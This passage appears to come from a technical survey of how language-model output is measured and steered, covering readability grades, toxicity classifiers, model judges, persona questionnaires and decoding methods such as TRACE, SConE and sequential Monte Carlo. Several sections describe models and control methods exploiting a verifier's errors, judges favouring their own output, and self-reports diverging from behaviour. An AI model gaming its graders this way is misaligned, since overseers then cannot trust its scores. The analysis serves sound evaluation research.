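"The doctor will see you after lunch" has seven words and nine syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 9/7 − 15.59, or about 2.3. "The physician will examine you after lunch" has the same number of words but twelve syllables, which raises the grade to 7.4. Most people would find the first sentence easier.

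The formula works to the extent that difficult texts tend to have long words and long sentences. A writer or a model can change either one without making the text easier to understand. Consider this sentence from an imaginary official letter, which has a grade of 9.3:

"You may appeal if the office refuses your application, unless the deadline has passed."

Cutting the linking words and adding full stops lowers the grade to 5.6:

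"You may appeal. The office refuses your application. The deadline has passed."

The second version looks simpler but omits the conditions. A reader could conclude that the office has already refused the application and that it is too late to appeal.

Short words can also be hard. "The claim lies in tort" means that a lawsuit concerns a civil wrong, such as negligence, and few people without legal training would understand it. The formula gives this sentence a grade of −1.8, below the first year of school. It gives "The elephant remembered the banana", which a young child could follow, a grade of 12.3. The formula also ignores word order, so shuffling the words of a sentence leaves the grade unchanged. Single sentences exaggerate these effects, because the formula is meant for longer passages, but the same changes made throughout a document would have similar effects.

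A readability grade can help an editor find difficult passages in ordinary writing. It is much less reliable as a training target, because a model rewarded for low grades can learn to use short words and sentences instead of explaining things clearly.

### Why no word list captures warmth or sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. If a model replies "You're right, well done" to a user who writes that 7 × 8 is 56, the reply is accurate, but the same reply would be sycophantic if the user had written 54. A word list will misjudge one of these replies because their words are identical and it must treat them alike.

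This argument applies to any test that uses only the reply, including a neural classifier. A rule could also use the user's message, but it would then have to determine whether the user was right. It can do that for multiplication, but not for most of what people discuss with a chatbot, such as whether a business plan is sound.

Warmth also depends on context. "I'm so sorry to hear that" may comfort someone whose father has died, but it sounds mechanical the fifth time and would be strange in reply to news of a promotion. Many students would find "Send me the draft tonight and we'll fix it together" warm, although it contains no obviously affectionate word.

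Word counts can still reveal a change across thousands of replies. For example, a developer might notice that a new version of a chatbot uses twice as many exclamation marks as the old one. But people would have to read the conversations to find out whether users consider the new version warmer.

### What rules do well

Many requirements concern the symbols in a reply, and rules are the right way to test them. A program can check without error whether a reply fits a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a piece of data must contain and the type of each. It can also confirm that a bank's reply includes a required legal notice word for word, or that a chatbot's reply doesn't open with "Great question!" Banning that phrase does not by itself prevent other flattery.

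Word-list checks take almost no compute and are easy to audit because anyone can read the list, see which entry blocked a text and remove that entry if it causes problems. A neural classifier provides no comparable explanation of its decisions.

The guarantee covers only what the rule states. A schema can require a number between 0 and 1 in a field called "confidence", but it cannot ensure that the number matches how often the model is right. Blocking a word's token may also fail to ban the word, because a model can often spell it with several combinations of tokens. If the single token for "attitude" is blocked, the model can still write "att" followed by "itude". Searching the finished text for the word avoids this problem.

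Rules can also save money when they run before more expensive steps. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes building a collection of training text by first discarding web pages based on their addresses alone, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address, before starting the heavy computing. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports knowingly blocking many harmless websites to catch more of the harmful ones. Such losses matter less in a collection of 173 million pages than when a user's question goes unanswered, though the removals from C4 show that the losses may be uneven.

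Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, use keywords as one layer of a guardrail for school chatbots. They began with about 20,000 harmful keywords. Treating every match alike would have caused too many false alarms, so they ranked the words by how much more often they occurred in unsafe queries than in safe ones. For example, a word found in 99 of 1,000 unsafe queries and 9 of 1,000 safe ones scores about 11, while a word equally common in both scores 1.

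The system first screens queries for the highest-ranked words. It applies the rest of the list only after a classifier has assessed the query's meaning and estimated the probability that it is harmful. If that probability is above 0.92, the system blocks the query. If it is between 0.04 and 0.92, the chatbot receives instructions for handling the topic safely, for instance by explaining the risks of a drug without saying how to obtain it. A second classifier checks the reply.

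On ToxicChat, a public test of toxicity detection, the whole system had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.608 for Qwen3Guard and 0.454 for Llama Guard 4, both moderation models. These scores do not show how much the keywords contributed. On XSTest the system scored 0.904, below Qwen3Guard's 0.951. Fei and colleagues attribute the lower score to deliberately stricter standards for schoolchildren.

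## Tests of classifiers, model judges and questionnaires

Measuring attributes that word lists miss requires considering the whole text. Researchers do this with trained classifiers, model judges, authorship tests and questionnaires. Each produces a number that researchers can check against other evidence, usually the judgement of people who read the same text.

### Classifiers

A toxicity classifier, trained on comments that people have labelled, gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses a threshold, often 0.5, above which a text counts as toxic.

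The best-studied example is Perspective API, which supplied the toxicity figures for GPT-2's word filter. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it for free since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

Perspective's training labels did not match its published definition of toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The annotators' instructions required only one of these two conditions, so a rude comment could count as toxic even if it would drive nobody away. The classifier also scores a text without the conversation around it, so "He's got some attitude!" gets the same score whether it comes from an admiring coach or an angry one.

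A toxicity score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of toxic texts, so that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic, but most real collections contain far less toxic text. Even if the scores are calibrated for the balanced collection, a text scoring 0.7 in a collection that is 5% toxic has only an 11% chance of being toxic.

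Changing the threshold doesn't help if the classifier measures the wrong attribute. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets from the US Congress, in which the F1 score against human labels of political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier's score also doesn't show whether people would disagree about a text, because a score of 0.5 could mean that annotators would split evenly or that the classifier has seen few similar texts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future tools report how much people agree.

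Some errors mainly affect particular groups. Perspective gives unduly high toxicity scores to African American English and to slurs that a group has reclaimed. In an early test by Jigsaw, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The errors also vary by language. One insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Researchers can measure these gaps but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data.

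### Changing scores and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. For the same set of prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 at publication in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023.

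Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same version of the classifier usually scores every method, but they can change too. When they rescored six systems from earlier research on reducing toxicity, one did worse relative to the others than before and another did better.

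Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody will then be able to get a Perspective score for a new model's output or rescore an old one. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores show how the tool behaved, but researchers can't use them to score a new method on the same scale.

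To compare a new method with one from 2021, a researcher therefore needs the older method's saved outputs and must score both sets with one current classifier. If the outputs are lost, the published percentages can't be compared with new ones. Choosing a replacement classifier is also difficult. Hartmann and colleagues found none available that both keeps a fixed, citable version and clearly states what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

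### How closely model judges agree with people

A model judge works from a written description of the attribute, so it needs no labelled examples. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats. The judge can choose the better of two texts, rate one text on a scale, or answer yes or no to each criterion in a list called a rubric. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 48,562 such criteria. Each has a positive or negative weight, so a program can combine the answers into one score.

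Raw agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading. If both call 90% of replies harmful, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, an observed agreement of 87% gives a kappa of only 0.28. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers harmful replies in mental health counselling, the judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39.

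The level of agreement among people is a rough ceiling on how well a model judge can agree with them. Three studies allow the two to be compared. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether replies broke the rules of a rubric on undesirable behaviour, *Chain of Risk* (2026) covered unsafe content in models' written reasoning, and *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) included how well a reply's tone and style suited the user.

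| Study | Attribute | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rubric violations | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Unsafe reasoning | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| *From Feelings to Metrics* | Fit of tone and style | 0.75 | 0.94 |

On tone and style, people agreed with one another far more than with the judge, so the judge's ratings did not capture something that people could recognise. On other attributes in the same study, kappa between the judge and people was as low as 0.03.

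A judge can also appear to agree with people better than they agree with one another, as *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found for genre, tone and style. This comparison favors the judge because the study measured its agreement with the combined human verdict, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. Other results for tone are weaker. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), the correlation between a judge's scores for respectful tone and the average human rating was 0.54 over 70 dialogues.

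Agreement about harm depends on the kind of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, reports a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges detect explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A high average can therefore hide poor performance on the cases that most need judgement.

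Persona is even harder to judge. *PersonaEval* (2025) asked models to identify which character was speaking in a dialogue, which a judge of role-play must be able to do. Most did worse than people, although the best three nearly always had the right character among their first two guesses. Those models are now more than a year old.

### Length, polish and the judge's own writing

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate.

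The effect of length varied more. Soumik measured it as the share of pairs in which a judge preferred a padded answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer judges may differ, so researchers need to repeat the test for the model they use. Otherwise, a steering method that makes replies longer or tidier could seem to make them warmer.

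Judges can also be lenient towards their own writing. Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met in its own output, and divided this by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On a coding test with objective answers, the ratio for GPT-5 was 20, although GPT-5 made few errors overall. On HealthBench it was 1.54 for GPT-5 and between 0.71 and 1.16 for the other eleven judges, so the bias is not universal. The HealthBench figures probably understate the bias, because the reference was a majority vote of five of the judges. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to the bias than those about accuracy. In a separate test, panels of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

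Such biases can distort a comparison even when overall agreement is good. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. It gave texts written with GPT models an average of 3.85 and those written with Claude models 3.56, while people gave them 3.52 and 3.40. The gap was 0.29 for the judge and 0.12 for people, so more than half of the apparent difference came from the judge.

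### Measuring an individual's writing style

An authorship-verification model takes two texts and predicts whether the same person wrote them. A style embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and is trained to place texts by the same author close together. Researchers can use either to test whether a language model can write like a particular person.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary authors. They gave the models five samples of an author's writing and a summary of the text to write. Authorship verifiers attributed about 95% to 97% of the generated news articles to the imitated author, but only 17% to 21% of the blog posts.

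The result for news is weak evidence that the models imitated style, because when four of them wrote from the summary alone, without seeing any of the author's work, 93% to 94% of the articles still passed. Each journalist tends to cover the same subjects, and the verifiers evidently relied partly on topic. For blogs, providing samples of the author's writing raised the pass rate from roughly 9% to 19%, which is better evidence that the models picked up some style.

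Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models with a style embedding. They first checked the embedding on human-written Amazon reviews, where it ranked a same-author pair as closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time. They then chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style and asked each model to imitate them in reviews of other kinds of product. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the originals was below the threshold that best separated human authors.

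Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5% and the other three models in none. However, Gemini's reviews contained 743 sentences copied exactly from the samples, and 690 even when the prompt prohibited copying. By comparison, two sets of reviews by the same people shared 58 sentences. The embedding had passed its test on human writing, but when Gupta and Ishihara applied it to a model's output, it gave higher scores for copying.

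The low scores of the other models are therefore more informative than Gemini's high score. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using forensic verification methods. Models given a prompt and a few samples still seldom reproduce an ordinary person's style.

### Questionnaires about persona

Psychologists often measure personality with questionnaires. A person rates statements such as "I am talkative" from 1 to 5, and the average rating across related statements is the score for a trait. Researchers can give the same statements to a language model. Models tend to answer consistently, but consistent answers don't necessarily describe how a model behaves.

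*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 questionnaire items written about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. This avoids the objection that questionnaires designed for humans measure the wrong traits in models. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five stable traits. The models also replied to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people and three model judges rated those replies for the same traits.

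The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings were noisy, but not enough to explain so low a figure, since they correlated at 0.51 with the judges' ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it much more guarded. Self-reports matched human ratings best on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40.

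The results for responsiveness show a danger in using model judges to validate questionnaires. Models' self-reports of this trait correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the self-reports and the judges' ratings both reflect a standard for a good assistant that differs somewhat from people's.

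Researchers can also ask users about the system. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) offers a 69-item questionnaire with statements such as "The system is polite in its dealings." Or researchers can measure traits directly in the outputs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) did this for 40 traits and found that personality varied about twice as much among ChatGPT models as among Gemini or Claude models.

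### Separate controls for self-report and behaviour

Even if self-report and behaviour correlate only weakly across models, they might still change together within one model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with steering vectors in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added the same vector, at the same strength, while a model answered a questionnaire and while it played two risk-taking games. In one, the player turns over cards for points until a bad card causes a loss. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst.

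The researchers built vectors in nine ways for four models with seven or eight billion weights. Five methods used descriptions of a personality, such as that of a thrill-seeker. Two used instructions for a specific game, and two used the model's own choices in a game. The researchers counted an effect only if it was far larger than the effects of random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Effect on self-report | Effect on behaviour |
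|---|---|---|
| Personality descriptions | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |
| Game instructions | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |

The instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

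The vectors that changed self-report were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them freely. They report on the project's web page that adding one of each moved self-report and behaviour in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the model described itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the opposite, in 77% of cases.

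These results are strong evidence against using a questionnaire to check whether control has changed a model's behaviour. However, they concern one trait in small models, and vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. These models may therefore have no general tendency to take risks that a questionnaire could measure.

### The effect of the chat template

A model's descriptions of itself also depend on formatting that users never see. This formatting, called a chat template, is the set of markers that software places around messages to separate the user's turns from the model's. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight models before and after their training as assistants, and ran the trained versions with and without the template. Maczan prompted the models to describe themselves, and a judge looked for disclaimers such as "I'm just an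 AI" and claims of experience such as "I feel".

| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 12% | 5.5% |
| After training, no template | 36% | 15% |
| After training, with template | 53% | 1% |

The template alone raised the rate of disclaimers by 17 percentage points, without any change to the weights. Over a third of the replies contained a disclaimer even without the template, so Maczan's description of it as a switch overstates its effect. In three of the models, adding a steering vector for disclaimers raised the rate without the template to at least the rate with it. A random vector had little effect in two of these models but lowered the rate by 25 points in the third, for unknown reasons.

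The judge matched one person's labels for disclaimers on all 87 replies checked. Maczan attributes this to the obvious wording of disclaimers, so the result is little evidence of how well the judge would detect subtler traits. A study that compares personas across models should at least use the same template for each model, or it may measure differences in formatting instead of persona.

### When one verifier both guides and grades

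Every instrument described so far makes mistakes, and control methods can exploit those mistakes. Suppose a developer generates ten replies, keeps the one that the verifier scores as most polite, and reports that score as the result. The reply is probably polite, but the verifier has probably also overrated it.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Each score is the sum of a reply's true politeness and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of ten replies will score about 2.2 points above average, but its true politeness will be only 1.1 points above average. With 100 replies, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Half of the reported gain is error in both cases, and the gap between score and true politeness grows with the number of replies.

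Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop on a larger scale, in which developers used Perspective to filter training data and then to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flagged harmless text in African American English, the filter removed that text from the training data, and a good toxicity score could not show that it was missing.

The remedy is to grade with a verifier that was not used to guide the text. In the simple model, a second verifier with independent errors would measure the true gain of 1.1 on average. A second verifier trained on the same labels may make the same mistakes as the first, so it should be trained on different data and, if it is a model judge, come from a different family than the models under test.

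People should also rate a random sample of the controlled outputs without knowing which method produced each one. A check on ordinary text is not enough, as Gemini's copied reviews show. The sample must be large enough to support the claim. With 100 texts per method, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish two methods of similar quality.

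## Experiments that score candidate text during generation

Developers can use a verifier to choose a model's output as well as to grade it. The software can score complete texts and keep the best one, score each possible next token, or score several unfinished texts and continue the promising ones.

### Choosing among complete texts

The simplest method is best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N complete texts. If each text independently has probability p of having the attribute, the chance that at least one of them has it is

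1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 0.5, ten texts will almost certainly include a good one. When p is 0.01, the chance of getting at least one good text is 63% with 100 texts and 95% with 300. When p is 0.0001, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 texts. The formula also assumes that the verifier correctly identifies good texts. Best-of-N doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works even through an interface that returns only finished text.

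Best-of-N favours high-scoring replies more strongly than exact conditioning does. In the earlier example of three replies, exact conditioning raises the probability of the most polite reply from 0.1 to 0.3. Best-of-10 raises it to 0.65, the chance that the reply appears at least once in ten draws. Exact conditioning lowers the probability of the rude reply from 0.6 to 0.2, while best-of-10 lowers it to 0.006, because it returns that reply only if all ten draws produce it. A developer may welcome the extra politeness, but best-of-10 departs further from the model's original probabilities than exact conditioning does.

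### GUARD's stories with positive endings

Rejection sampling avoids this distortion, and GUARD makes it faster by training the model first. Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on short stories with negative openings and positive endings. They gave a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar stories two-sentence openings that a sentiment classifier scored below 0.05 for positivity. A story met the requirement if its last sentence scored above 0.98. Only 0.5% of the model's stories met it, so rejection sampling took an average of 200 attempts per accepted story.

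Training starts with a prompt that asks for a positive ending, which makes acceptable stories less rare. The software then repeatedly samples stories and adjusts the weights to make the accepted ones more likely. As the model improves, it produces more accepted stories to learn from. The acceptance rate rose to 30.6%, or about three attempts per accepted story. Because training samples 1.5 million stories, the method saves computing only after the developer has generated roughly 7,600 accepted stories.

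Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the stories more alike. The prompted stories averaged 0.956 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.868 for GUARD and 0.876 for the exact conditional distribution. The prompted stories also turned positive abruptly and too early. In a simpler test, where 30-token texts had to contain the word "amazing", prompting tended to put the word near the beginning.

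The story experiment shows that training can greatly reduce the computation needed to generate texts with a rare attribute, without making the texts more uniform. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the endings, because a cheerful last sentence could pass the classifier without fitting the plot.

### Early methods for reweighting tokens

Methods that score only complete texts waste computation on texts that go wrong early. Token reweighting instead multiplies each candidate token's probability by the forecast F, the expected verifier score of the finished text. Estimating F by sampling is slow and works poorly for rare attributes. If 1% of continuations have the attribute, a sample of 20 will contain none of them 82% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

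Four methods from 2019 to 2021 replaced this sampling with trained models:

| Method | Approximation |
|---|---|
| PPLM, the plug-and-play method | A small classifier reads the activations, and its gradient indicates how to shift them towards the attribute before each token |
| GeDi | A small model estimates how likely the text so far would be with the attribute and without it, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a forecast |
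| FUDGE | A classifier learns to predict the attribute of the finished text from its opening |
| DExperts | The ratio of the expert's probability for a token to the anti-expert's stands in for the token's effect on the odds of the attribute |

GeDi and DExperts would give good forecasts if the large model continued texts much as their small models do. FUDGE needs labelled examples and a new classifier for each attribute. PPLM repeats its calculation at every token, which makes it about 40 times slower than ordinary generation.

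The original scores for these methods are a poor guide to how well they work. When Lorandi and Belz repeated a test of positive and negative sentiment, DExperts achieved the requested sentiment 50.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% in the original paper. PPLM scored 82.2%, slightly above its original 78.8%. Across eight such comparisons, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. The new DExperts result is no better than chance, so Lorandi and Belz may have applied the method incorrectly.

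### TRACE

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) introduced TRACE, which calculates the forecast exactly for a simpler model that imitates the language model. This is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which produces text by moving between hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the next token and the next state. Weng and colleagues fitted one HMM to ten million samples from Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The HMM would write poor text by itself, but TRACE uses it only for forecasts. Gemma-2B still supplies the original token probabilities.

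The verifier must also be simple. TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text. If the attribute is non-toxicity, a slur gets a low weight and an ordinary word gets a weight near 1.

Suppose an HMM has two states, calm and angry. The tokens it produces have an average weight of 1 in the calm state and 0.5 in the angry state. The calm state leads to another calm state 90% of the time, and the angry state leads to another angry state 70% of the time. The expected score for one more token is

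- from calm: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
- from angry: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

For two more tokens, the calculation multiplies each term by the one-token result for the state it leads to:

- from calm: 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.89
- from angry: 0.3 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.51

Each extra token adds only one such step, even though the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. The software can calculate these values in advance. During generation, it works out which states each candidate token would probably lead to and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. This adds about 10% to generation time. A new attribute requires only new token weights, which take seconds to fit.

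TRACE's verifier is in effect a weighted word list, so it gives a text the same score regardless of word order. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity more accurately. TRACE's forecast of later text partly compensates for this weakness, because it lowers the probability of a harmless word that often leads to an insult.

In the main test, GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times each. Perspective scored the continuations.

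| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25.4% | 25.57 |
| GPT-2 Large with TRACE | 1.6% | 29.83 |
| Gemma-2B | 23% | 15.75 |
| Gemma-2B with TRACE | 2% | 17.68 |

These reductions are large, and fluency fell only modestly. GPT-4, used as a judge, also rated the Gemma-2B texts less toxic with TRACE and almost as fluent. Weng and colleagues compared TRACE with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse texts. DPO reduced the figure for Gemma-2B to 6%, but its texts were less varied.

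The paper's comparisons with older methods are less reliable, because most of those scores come from earlier papers. It lists PPLM's toxicity rate as 51.8%, twice that of uncontrolled GPT-2, even though PPLM was used to reduce toxicity. This is probably because Perspective changed between the measurements, as Pozzobon and colleagues found in their study of rescored outputs.

Weng and colleagues also used TRACE for personas. They fitted token weights for 76 characters, using about 300 questions and answers for each. A classifier rated GPT-2's replies as closer to the character with TRACE than with a prompt in the vast majority of cases. But GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was a weak baseline. One of the paper's examples suggests that TRACE captured vocabulary more than voice. When asked to define freedom as Thor, Gemma-2B with TRACE began with "Loki, the son of Odin",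 which describes Thor's world from outside.

Another limitation is that the HMM makes little use of context, as Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*. For example, its predictions barely changed when the person who had just been fired was an employee instead of a coach. They also proved that the number of hidden states limits how much information the HMM can carry about the preceding text. With 1,024 states, the limit is 10 bits, enough to record the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

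Their improved version uses the language model's activations to estimate the HMM's current state. This made the HMM's next-token predictions much better, but the toxicity rate for GPT-2 Large fell only from 1.6% to 1.5%. The extra generation time was 14%. Better forecasts may help more with attributes that are more context-dependent than toxicity.

### SConE

SConE, the method that Ahmed and colleagues proposed in 2025, works with a neural verifier. For each new token, the software does the following:

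1. It takes the language model's ten most likely next tokens.
2. It drafts a rough continuation for each one. To save time, it revises the drafts with a smaller model that fills in missing words.
3. It runs the verifier on each draft and calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the draft would alter the score.
4. It uses the smaller model's word probabilities to calculate the average embedding of similar texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, and a text's embedding here is the average over its tokens.
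5. It estimates the forecast, multiplies each candidate's probability by the result, rescales the products to sum to one and draws a token.

The estimate in the last step is

F ≈ φ(s) + g · (ē − e)

Here φ(s) is the verifier's score for the draft s, g is the gradient, e is the draft's embedding and ē is the average embedding of similar texts. As a simplified example, let each embedding be a single number. If the draft scores 0.40, the gradient is 0.3, the draft's embedding is 2.0 and the average embedding is 2.5, the estimate is 0.40 + 0.3 × (2.5 − 2.0) = 0.55.

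The formula assumes that the verifier's score changes linearly with a text's embedding near the draft. The average score of many texts then depends only on their average embedding, so the software doesn't have to run the verifier on each text. But the approximation can fail when a small edit greatly changes the meaning, such as adding "not" to a compliment.

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3.2. They generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each of 400 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic. Best-of-N chose each continuation from ten candidates. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

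| Method | All prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 37.25% | 10% | 64.5% | 12.18 |
| Best-of-N | 2.75% | 1% | 4.5% | 15.46 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0% | 14.88 |

With SConE, one prompt out of 400 had a toxic continuation, compared with 11 for best-of-N and 149 without control. SConE's perplexity was slightly lower than best-of-N's, so the improvement did not reduce fluency.

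The same classifier guided and graded the text, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the classifier's errors. SConE also used more computation, since a 25-token continuation requires about 250 drafts and verifier scores, whereas best-of-N scored only ten texts. Best-of-N might have closed much of the gap with a larger N. The continuations were also only a sentence or two long, which is too short to test a persona.

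SConE had a clearer advantage when the attribute was rare. Ahmed and colleagues tried to make the model produce toxic text instead of avoid it. SConE produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 37% for best-of-N. This stronger control made the text substantially less fluent, with a perplexity over all prompts of 23.87 for SConE and 13.97 for best-of-N.

The other tests add little evidence. In a test of topic control, SConE raised the average verifier score to 99.1 out of 100, but the score was already 91.9 without control. For positive film reviews, the preprint's table and text give conflicting results for best-of-N, so it is unclear how much SConE improves on it.

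### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo combines features of best-of-N and token reweighting. The software keeps a set of unfinished texts, extends each one and scores how promising it is. It then draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the scores, so high-scoring texts tend to be copied and low-scoring ones dropped. For example, if four unfinished replies have politeness forecasts of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected numbers of copies in a new set of four are 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4.

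Scoring text during generation can save a lot of computation. Suppose a text must pass two stages to have the attribute, with a 10% chance at each stage, so that the overall chance p is 0.01. Best-of-30 succeeds 26% of the time. If the software can recognise the texts that pass the first stage and copy them to refill the set of 30, it succeeds about 92% of the time. This advantage disappears if only the last few words reveal the attribute, as with a sarcastic ending.

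*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* gives the standard form of the calculation. 

When a token v extends an unfinished text s, this 2026 paper multiplies the text's weight by

ψ(sv) / ψ(s)

ψ is the score for an unfinished text. At the end, the verifier's score for the complete text replaces the last value of ψ. The intermediate scores cancel out, so errors in them waste computation but do not change the target distribution. With enough texts, the results approach the exact conditional distribution, provided that ψ is never zero for an opening that could still succeed. If there are too few texts, those that remain may all share one opening.

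Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) built a general system of this kind in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. It accepts both rules and semantic requirements, and shifts computation towards promising texts during generation.

The results depend heavily on the quality of ψ, which a model can learn. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) trained such a model over several rounds, using samples from each round to improve the next. The task was to write toxic stories, which the original model rarely did. The samples came closer to the target distribution with each round and surpassed those from two standard fine-tuning methods, including DPO. The final tests kept 50 unfinished texts at a time, so the method still required far more computing than ordinary generation.

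*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compared methods using the same amount of computing. It used a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The task was again to produce toxic text. Best-of-N improved slowly as computing increased, and sequential Monte Carlo improved faster. Adding the verifier's gradient took so much time that this version fell behind the others. SConE uses gradients differently, but this result is a reason to compare it with other methods using the same amount of computing too.

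The paper's own method, which learns the forecasts in advance, did best. It also did best according to a second classifier that had no role in guiding the text. This is better evidence than SConE's toxicity test, because errors specific to the guiding classifier cannot explain the result. However, the experiment used only 15 prompts.

### Longer texts and larger models

Some recent experiments use longer texts. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) generated 100-token continuations and also graded them with a separate classifier. Yidou-Weng and colleagues generated 1,000-token texts with forecasts that covered the next 128 tokens, and toxicity still fell with little change in fluency. A limited forecast may be enough for toxicity, which a few words can reveal, but not for a persona that has to stay consistent throughout.

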